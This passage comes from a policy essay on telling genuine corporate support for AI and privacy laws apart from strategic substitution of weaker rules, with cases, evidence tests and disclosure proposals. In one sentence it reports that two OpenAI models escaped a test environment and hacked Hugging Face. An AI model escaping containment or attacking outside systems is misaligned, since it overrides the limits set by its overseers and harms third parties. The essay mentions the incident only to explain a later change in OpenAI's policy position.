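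The estimate is also very weak evidence about frontier laws. Wagener counted state bills on every kind of AI, with 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. A hospital that delays buying an AI system because of a state rule on medical decisions would count towards his total. A yearly audit of a handful of developers seems unlikely to slow that hospital down. Even if the estimate were exactly right, most of the savings would have to come from overriding laws that the FRONTIER Act leaves in place.

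CCIA has also fought state bills directly. In May 2026 it asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA welcomed the White House framework in March but was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted in July praising the FRONTIER Act. Its absence from that list is weak evidence of opposition, but the pattern resembles Amazon's general support for a federal privacy law.

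### Campaign money from companies and from executives

Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked Alex Bores over the RAISE Act, campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz back it personally, but OpenAI does not fund it.

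So Brockman's money has funded attacks on the sponsor of a law that his company praised. He and the company may really disagree, since an executive doesn't need colleagues' approval to make a donation. OpenAI may also benefit from both the praise and the attacks, gaining goodwill from its endorsements while legislators elsewhere learn that sponsoring a strict bill can make them a target. The donations alone don't show which explanation is right, and they are better evidence of Brockman's preferences than of OpenAI's.

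Meta and Anthropic have spent company money, so their spending reflects company policy. Meta set up super PACs in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift fits Anthropic's public support for regulation and cost far more than a press release, but it also gives the company influence over the politicians who will write the rules. Brad Carson, who criticised the June draft, helped start the Public First network. He opposed overriding the states before Anthropic's gift, but a legislator weighing his criticism should know about the connection.

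### The case for one national rule

A frontier model is a single product, and a developer can't realistically train one version for Illinois and another for Ohio. The strictest state therefore makes policy for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. If that state adopts a bad rule, such as a required test that wastes months of safety researchers' time, everyone is worse off.

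States also lack the resources to regulate frontier AI well. Judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon may require classified information, and Lehane argues that no state can match the federal government's expertise and access. Qualified auditors are scarce, and they would spend their time rewriting reports if ten states each required a slightly different audit. A company that has lost control of a model should be calling one office that can act instead of checking ten states' definitions of an incident.

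OpenAI wants the United States to lead an international forum, and a national rule would also make it easier for the country to negotiate common standards with other governments.

The political argument may be the strongest. Congress has failed for years to pass a comprehensive privacy law, partly because of disagreements over pre-emption. Some Republicans and much of the industry want pre-emption more than anything else in a frontier bill, so any federal law might have to include a ceiling to pass. In exchange, the law could include the power to stop a dangerous model, which none of the three state laws includes. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is possible within a few years could reasonably accept that trade, even if it meant losing every state audit.

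### What a ceiling would cost

The main objection is that a ceiling stops states from improving the law, which is how the current rules came about. California required disclosure, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. A ceiling set at California's level in January 2026 would have prevented the Illinois law, and the federal bills of that summer might then have had no audit requirement to copy. Even Lehane credits the states with making a national standard easier to reach.

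Supporters of a ceiling can answer that the FRONTIER Act would not freeze the rules. An under secretary of commerce would have to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and update them where appropriate. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties, so they could still enforce them if the Justice Department did not act.

Those are real protections, but both depend on the federal rules being good. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, and an administration that wanted lighter rules could write them. The sponsors' summary also describes a power to raise the thresholds that determine which companies the law covers, but not to lower them. If a cheap model that used little computing power proved dangerous, the under secretary could not extend the law to it, and if the federal rules were a ceiling, states might be unable to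 require audits of it either.

As in the worked example, a rule that makes later strengthening harder has to offer the public more in return. A permanent ceiling is worth accepting only if the federal rule is already better than the rules states would probably adopt over the following years. The July bill might meet that standard if its verifiers and emergency powers worked as intended, but the White House framework clearly would not.

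A federal floor avoids the problem but gives companies less. They could still face an unusual rule in one state, and CCIA might see little improvement on the current patchwork. But companies would get common definitions, and states would have less reason to write their own laws once a decent federal one existed. States could reduce duplication further by accepting federal audits in place of their own, as Illinois already allows.

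As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals. Bills that don't pass by the start of January expire with the current Congress, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to reintroduce theirs in a House with a Democratic majority.

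## How to tell genuine support from substitution

The table lists the main disputes, the weaker rule in each and what became of it.

| Case | Stricter rule | Weaker rule | Who backed the weaker rule | What passed | Later strengthened? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California privacy, 2018 | Mactaggart's ballot measure | AB 375 | Mactaggart, as a compromise; a business coalition welcomed it | AB 375 | Yes, by voters in 2020 |
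| Washington privacy, 2019–2021 | Bill with a limited right to sue | The same bill without one | Microsoft, TechNet | Neither | Separate health-data law with a right to sue, 2023 |
| Virginia privacy, 2021 | None in Virginia; California's law elsewhere | Amazon's draft | Amazon, Microsoft | A law based on the draft | Not in its basic structure |
| Connecticut privacy, 2020–2022 | Duff's bill | Maroney's compromise | State Privacy and Security Coalition, Consumer Reports | The compromise | Yes, in 2023 and 2025 |
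| Alaska privacy, 2021–2022 | HB 159 | Virginia's law | Trade groups | Neither | No law to strengthen |
| Maine privacy, 2024 | O'Neil's bill | Keim's bill | Meta, trade groups | Neither | No law to strengthen |
| Children's safety in the states, 2024–2026 | Duties on platforms | Age checks by app stores | Meta | Each kind, in different states | Mixed |
| Children's safety in Congress, 2026 | Senate bill with a duty of care | House bill without one | House negotiators; industry's part is unproven | Neither so far | No law to strengthen |
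| California chatbots, 2025–2026 | Common Sense Media's ballot measure | OpenAI's ballot measure | OpenAI | Neither; legislators passed SB 1119 | Too early to say |
| California AI labels, 2024 | AB 3211, April text | AB 3211, August text | OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe | Neither; the narrower SB 942 passed | Yes, in 2025 |
| California frontier AI, 2024–2025 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Anthropic | SB 53 | Separate laws on AI evaluators and auditors, 2026 |
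| New York frontier AI, 2025–2026 | RAISE Act, June text | SB 53's text | Governor Hochul; Tech:NYC wanted something close to it | A slightly stricter version of SB 53 | Not yet |
| Illinois frontier AI, 2026 | SB 3261 | SB 3444 | OpenAI | SB 315, which falls between them | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Federal frontier AI, 2025–2026 | State laws | Federal override with few duties | OpenAI and Google in 2025, Meta | Neither so far | No law to strengthen |

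### How far the cases can be compared

The weaker rule became law in six of the fourteen rows, at least in some states. That fraction isn't a success rate, since we know about these cases only because a dispute became public. Quiet successes are mostly missing. The public learned what Amazon thought of Washington's 2017 biometric law only when Reuters obtained internal documents years later, and nobody can count the strict bills that legislators decided not to introduce. Sincere endorsements are missing too, since reporters have little to write about when a company supports a bill that passes without a fight.

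The rows also overlap, because the same few trade groups appear in most of the privacy cases and the weaker texts in Alaska and Maine both drew on Virginia's law. Much of the evidence on privacy comes from campaigners. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State ‘Privacy’ Laws*, for example, divides state laws into only two groups, "industry-drafted" (17 states) and "citizen-centric", with no place for a compromise like Connecticut's. The last column also doesn't account for the laws' ages. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 has had far less time to change than a California law from 2018.

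So the cases can't show how often companies engage in substitution. They are more useful for finding flaws in a test of motive, because one good counterexample is enough to reveal a flaw.

### What makes an endorsement costly to fake

An endorsement is good evidence of genuine support only if companies that want the rule are much more likely to endorse it than companies that only fear a stricter one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that legislators think the two motives are equally likely, and that 90% of companies that want the rule would endorse it, as would 80% of companies that only fear a stricter one. An endorsement then raises the probability of genuine support from 50% to just 53%.

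Suppose legislators ask the company to support an amendment that adds independent audits. If 40% of companies that want the rule would agree, but only 5% of the others, agreement raises the probability that the company wants the rule from 50% to 89%. A refusal lowers it only to 39%, because most sincere supporters would also refuse. In tests like this, a refusal can therefore be much weaker evidence than an agreement.

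A signal of support is reliable only if sending it hurts a company that doesn't want the rule more than one that does. Spending a lot of money, as Anthropic did when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, isn't enough, because political influence is useful to a company whatever it wants from the law.

When Snap endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in January 2024, the advocacy group Accountable Tech (2024) called on it to leave NetChoice, the trade association that was lobbying against the bill. Leaving would have signaled genuine support because it would have stopped Snap's dues from paying for the opposition. Snap would have had less reason to leave if it wanted only the credit for an endorsement, since it would have lost an ally against the bill.

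### Conduct towards the stricter bill

The most useful evidence is usually what the company did about the stricter bill while it was pending. OpenAI's lobbyists worked against AB 1064, California's strict chatbot bill, and a few months later the company proposed a ballot measure that mirrored the milder law. Either fact alone would be weak evidence, but together they suggest that OpenAI wanted to keep the existing rules.

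This test misleads when the stricter bill has real defects. The April text of AB 3211 had several, so BSA's opposition is weak evidence of whether its members Microsoft and Adobe wanted a labelling law. Objecting to a particular clause and proposing a replacement is more consistent with genuine support than objecting to the whole bill.

Records from the time are also important. OpenAI said in 2026 that it had supported SB 53, but *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025.

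Timing is a related test. A company that would prefer no rule has no reason to support a weak one until a strict one could pass. OpenAI's chatbot measure fits that pattern, since OpenAI proposed it only after Common Sense Media had proposed a stricter ballot measure.

Late support for a bill shows that a company is under pressure, but pressure can also push it towards the stricter rule. The Hill's *Snap endorses Kids Online Safety Act ahead of tech CEO hearing* reported Snap's support for the act (KOSA) about a week before Snap's chief executive was due to testify to the Senate about child safety. Alix Fraser of Issue One said the timing was "no coincidence" but welcomed the endorsement anyway. The hearing probably explains the date, but KOSA was the strict rule and its duty of care would apply to Snap, so the endorsement didn't help a weaker bill displace it.

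A company can also change its mind because the facts have changed. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. A month earlier, two of its own models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reason to repair its reputation, but it had also just learned that a model can do damage before its release.

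The exact date of an endorsement can also matter. OpenAI announced its support for SB 1119, California's new chatbot law, on 9 September 2026, but its letter to Governor Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), is dated 28 August, three days before the legislature's final votes. The endorsement is therefore slightly better evidence of genuine support than the announcement date suggests, though it came too late to affect much of the bill's text.

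Another test is whether a company keeps supporting a bill after legislators strengthen it. TechNet stopped supporting Washington's privacy bill when legislators added a limited right to sue. But a sincere supporter can also oppose an amendment that raises different problems. For example, a company might want annual audits and still oppose a ban on unsafe releases. The test is most informative when the amendment adds more of what the company says it values, such as an earlier deadline for a report it has called essential.

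Genuine supporters of a weaker rule should also keep backing it after the stricter bill is defeated, though outsiders can rarely check this clearly. In 2021, trade groups urged Alaska's legislators to adopt Virginia's privacy law instead of HB 159, a stricter bill. The following March, Microsoft's Ryan Harkins gave a House committee a 30-minute presentation on data privacy and answered its questions, and HB 159 went no further, according to Zeng and colleagues. If the groups had wanted Virginia's law for its own sake, they had every reason to ask for it again. Zeng and colleagues don't record any such effort, but they compared lobbying only up to the session after the hearing. Even if the groups never asked again, there could be an innocent explanation, such as the lack of a willing sponsor.

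### What the text does

A company that wants to avoid strict rules will value a proposal that forbids them or that lapses when Congress acts. SB 3444 in Illinois, for example, would have given way to even a weaker federal rule. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed an imbalance in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, where pre-emption was "specified far more fully" than the definitions and testing methods that the new duties would need. A good way to extend this test is to compare how precisely a proposal sets out what the company gains and what it must do.

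A federal bill that overrides state laws is not always a weaker substitute. The 2022 federal privacy bill would have overridden many state laws, but it was stronger than almost all of them. Companies can sincerely want a single national rule, and a rule that stops states from going further is worrying mainly when its own requirements are weak.

Another test is whether the rule requires anything the company doesn't already do. OpenAI's chatbot measure does badly here because it mostly repeated existing law. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 also does fairly badly, since the company was already publishing a safety framework.

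But this test measures the burden on the company, and a rule that places little burden on its supporter may still benefit the public a good deal. OpenAI had already improved its own safeguards by the time it asked for additions to SB 53, and it said the improvements took "substantial engineering work" and delayed research. The additions might have required little more of OpenAI, but they would have made other large developers match its safeguards and kept OpenAI from dropping them quietly.

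A new duty can also be less demanding than it looks. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that an Illinois auditor can't meaningfully check a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

Legislators should also ask which companies a rule would bind. Meta campaigned for age checks that Apple and Google would have to perform, and Apple supports a duty of care that would mainly bind social networks. A duty that falls on rivals shows that support is self-interested, but it makes substitution a less likely explanation, because a company that gains from its rivals' costs really does want the rule. Alcoa, for example, would probably have wanted the 2009 carbon bill even if no stricter one had been likely.

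Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the additions OpenAI wanted could become a "moat" against smaller competitors. OpenAI had made much the same argument in 2025, when it wanted fewer state requirements and warned that early-stage teams often couldn't absorb the costs. The argument is weaker for SB 53 than for most laws because most of its duties don't apply to small companies, so Kimura's worry depends on the requirements eventually applying to more companies. He also thought the protections might be necessary even if they also became a moat.

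The remaining test of the text is who wrote it. Virginia's privacy bill came from an Amazon lobbyist, and the sponsor's account of this is some of the best evidence in any of the cases. But in Louisiana, Meta's wording added age checks to a bill that kept its limit on advertising. In New York, no company needed to draft anything, because Hochul could copy a public statute from California. Advocates also supply text, as EPIC and Consumer Reports did with their model privacy bill. Company authorship is a good reason to check what the text leaves out, but legislators still have to judge the text itself.

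### Trade groups and political money

Like Snap, X endorsed KOSA while belonging to a group that opposed it, and Accountable Tech's *The Two Faces of Big Tech* criticizes the company for doing so. The paper says NetChoice is working to overturn technology regulation in at least 27 states while its member companies tell the public they support reform.

A company's membership in a trade group is weak evidence of what the company wants, because the group works on dozens of issues and its members disagree. Meta belonged to CCIA while CCIA opposed the app-store bills that Meta was lobbying for. Judging Meta by its membership would mean concluding that its support for the bills was a pretence, which is hard to believe given how much work it put into them. It is more informative to ask whether the company tried to change the group's position, as Meta did without success.

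Political spending needs to be judged with the same care. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, had raised over $100 million. Transformer reported that OpenAI distanced itself from the group in May 2026, the same week it endorsed SB 315. That statement is some evidence of the company's position, but making it was much easier than persuading its president to stop giving would have been.

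### Two endorsements scored

OpenAI's chatbot ballot measure and its endorsement of SB 315 came about five months apart. Scoring both shows how much the result depends on the particular endorsement, even for the same company. For SB 315, the stricter rule is SB 3261, which would have banned unsafe releases.

| Test | Chatbot ballot measure, December 2025 | Endorsement of SB 315, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
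| Position on the stricter rule | Substitution: OpenAI had lobbied against AB 1064 | Unclear: it had backed SB 3444 and had not publicly supported SB 3261, but no public record shows that it asked for the ban's removal |
| Timing | Substitution: it followed Common Sense Media's move to the ballot | Substitution: it followed a month of criticism, with SB 3261 still pending |
| Survival | Unclear: OpenAI soon accepted a stricter joint measure, but only as part of a deal that dropped the right to sue | Genuine so far: it later supported audits in a Massachusetts bill |
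| Effect on other rules | Substitution: with more votes, it would have cancelled the rival measure | Genuine: equivalent federal rules can replace the duties only if they include audits |
| New duties | Substitution: it mostly repeated SB 243 | Genuine: no state had required these audits |
| Who carries the duties | No help: OpenAI and its rivals already carried them | Genuine: OpenAI is one of the few companies that the audits cover |
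| Authorship | Weakly substitution: OpenAI proposed the text, though openly | Genuine: the sponsor and a safety group shaped it, and news reports don't list OpenAI among the sources of amendments |
| Trade groups and money | No help: the trade groups also opposed stricter rules | Unclear: OpenAI broke with the trade groups, but its president funds a super PAC that opposes state AI rules |

Five tests suggest that the ballot measure was a substitute, and none suggests genuine support. These results aren't independent, because most of them follow from the same two facts: the measure changed very little, and it competed with one that would have changed a lot. Those two facts still make a strong case for substitution. Anyone who thinks OpenAI wanted the measure for its own sake has to explain why the company would sponsor a statewide campaign for rules that mostly existed already.

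OpenAI's support for SB 315 looks genuine on five tests. Four of those results come from the bill's text, which shows that OpenAI accepted a real burden, but not that it would have asked for that burden if no stricter rule had been in prospect. The timing suggests that it might not have. The most reasonable conclusion is that by May OpenAI found SB 315 acceptable, and perhaps better than no law, partly because of public pressure. A letter asking the sponsor to remove the ban on unsafe releases would change this assessment considerably, as would evidence that OpenAI was willing to support the ban.

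Adding up the results would be a mistake, because a company could score well on authorship by hiding its drafting, and one clear reversal like TechNet's is stronger evidence than several weak signs. Each score also applies to a single endorsement rather than to the company. Anthropic, for instance, risked more by supporting SB 3261 with the ban still in it than by endorsing SB 53.

### What legislators and advocates can do

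The most practical step is to ask companies for written positions on named amendments. In Montana, the lobbyist Andrew Kingman praised Senator Zolnikov's privacy draft at a hearing as sensible and balanced, while privately urging him to abandon the model it followed. A written position would have made it harder for Kingman to hold both views.

Congress already has a procedure for this. After the January 2024 hearing on child safety, senators sent the companies written questions. Snap (2024) replied with details such as the number of people working on safety and moderation, which had fallen from 3,051 in 2021 to 2,226 in 2023. A company that can answer that question can also say which clauses of a bill it supports. For a frontier AI bill, legislators might ask:

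- Do you support each section of this bill, including any section on liability?
- Would you support it if it also required an outside review of whether your precautions are adequate?
- Would you still support it if the stricter bill were withdrawn tomorrow?
- Which of your trade associations oppose it, and have you asked them to stop?

A company can lie when it answers the third question, but its later conduct may expose the lie. Asking the first question would have prevented some of the confusion in Illinois about OpenAI's view of the liability shield.

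Legislators can ask companies that make voluntary commitments similar questions. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits their companies to internal controls and independent external auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills the same month, but does not report that one led to the other. In the experiments on voluntary programmes, however, support for regulation fell most when a whole industry took part, and this accord includes most of the leading American developers. Legislators could ask each signatory to support a law that requires exactly what the accord promises, since a company that intends to keep its promises would give up little by agreeing.

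Sponsors should also keep the stricter bill alive until the governor has signed the weaker one. Mactaggart withdrew his ballot measure only after Brown had signed AB 375. However, two bills take up more of a small staff's time and can divide supporters, as also happens when industry floods a legislature with alternatives. A sponsor can reduce these problems by keeping the stricter provisions ready as amendments to a single bill.

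Legislators in different states can help one another by comparing the positions lobbyists take in each state. For example, Kingman accepted the same model in Maryland that he called too hard to follow in Montana. Zeng and colleagues propose a shared database of lobbyists' positions, which would let any legislator find such a contradiction in minutes. Color of Change reports that legislators from several states have already held a hearing to share information.

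Legislators who accept a weaker rule can write it so that it's easier to strengthen later. A federal law can set a minimum standard and let states go further. A review date forces the legislature to return to the subject, and it's safer than an expiry date, which would put the whole law at risk. The law can also schedule new duties in advance. SB 315 adds audits in 2028, and SB 1119 extends its audits to smaller companies in 2032, both without another vote. But a long delay gives opponents years to repeal a duty before anyone has seen it work, so it would be safer to start early with the largest companies and add the others later.

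Advocates should decide what they would accept before a company offers to fund their campaign. In the worked example, they would refuse the weak rule once the strict rule's chance of passing exceeded 40%. Real advocates will disagree about that chance and about what the weak rule is worth, but it's better to have that argument before the offer.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that advocacy groups agree on a list of "non-negotiables" for privacy, including limits on data collection and a right to sue. A common list would make it harder for a company to settle with one group alone, as OpenAI did with Common Sense Media. But no comprehensive state privacy law includes a broad right to sue, so a coalition that followed this list strictly would have had to oppose all of these laws, including Maryland's. A list of acceptable trades would be more useful. For example, advocates might give up the right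 to sue in return for a strict limit on data collection and a well-funded enforcement office.

An assessment of a law should also consider its effect on later negotiations. Transformer argued in 2026 that the Illinois audits had become "table stakes" for any federal deal, and that each new state requirement strengthens safety advocates' position in Congress. If that's right, a modest law with one new duty may be worth more than a longer law that only repeats existing ones.

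### Disclosing who wrote a bill and who lobbied on it

Members of the OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the main official guidance, the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Transparency and Integrity in Lobbying*, in May 2024. According to the Embedding Project, the recommendation is the first international standard on lobbying, and the revised version calls for a "regulatory footprint" in public decisions. The Good Lobby (2024), which scores companies on their lobbying disclosures, describes the related idea of a "legislative footprint" as a record of the lobbyists consulted while a proposal was being developed.

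Actual disclosure rules fall well short of this. CEP Magazine (2024), summarizing an OECD report, reports that only 17 of the 38 OECD members define lobbying in their rules, and only eight of those require lobbyists to disclose the specific legislation they are targeting. American states vary just as much, as the lobbying records of Maine and Utah show.

Even a complete list of a legislator's contacts might not show who supplied a bill's text. Marsden told a Virginia committee that he'd had calls with "dozens of stakeholders" about his privacy bill. A footprint that listed them all would have included Amazon's lobbyist without showing that he had supplied the text. Zeng and colleagues ask that committee reports identify any model language and the source of outside edits. A legislature could do this with little effort by requiring sponsors to attach any draft they received and name the sender.

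That rule would have gaps as well. In Utah, a constituent who was a lawyer for technology companies supplied the first wording of the privacy law, so the disclosure would have to name the lawyer's clients. The rule would also reveal little about a case like New York's, where the governor copied another state's law and it is unclear who asked her to. To show who did, her office would have to disclose its meetings and correspondence about the bill. Zeng and colleagues recommend disclosure but don't test whether it leads to stronger laws. Disclosure would at least help outsiders apply the test of authorship, which they often can't do without a leak or an unusually candid sponsor.

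Disclosure can cover a company's trade groups too. The OECD's guidance, as The Good Lobby summarizes it, recommends that companies' voluntary disclosures address social responsibility in their public policy work. For bills like these, a useful disclosure would list each trade group's position beside the company's own and explain any conflict. Accountable Tech has had to piece this together from public statements and memberships, which can't show whether Snap argued against NetChoice's position within the group. If companies disclosed what they had asked their trade groups to do, outsiders could distinguish a real disagreement like Meta's from a convenient one.

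### Whether motive matters if the rule is good

Someone might object that the distinction doesn't matter, because a law that requires audits protects people equally well whether the companies behind it were sincere or frightened, and legislators can read the text for themselves. Much of this is right. In the worked example, the public should accept a purely strategic offer if it falls within a certain range. Rejecting a good bill because of who supports it would be a serious mistake, and companies might stop endorsing good bills if they were accused every time they did.

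Legislators can learn something about their bargaining position from a company's motive. If a company would prefer no rule and endorses a weak one anyway, it probably thinks the strict bill has a good chance of passing. Its lobbyists may have counted the votes more carefully than the sponsor, so the sponsor has a reason to hold out for a stricter rule. Legislators can't draw the same inference when a company wants the weak rule for its own sake.

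A company's motive also helps predict what it will do after the governor signs the law. Later amendments, regulations and lawsuits can change the law's effect, and Congress can override it. A company that wanted the law has some reason to defend it, while one that only wanted to avoid stricter rules has a reason to weaken it once that threat has gone. Legislators who suspect substitution should therefore write more of what they want into the statute and rely less on the company's later goodwill.
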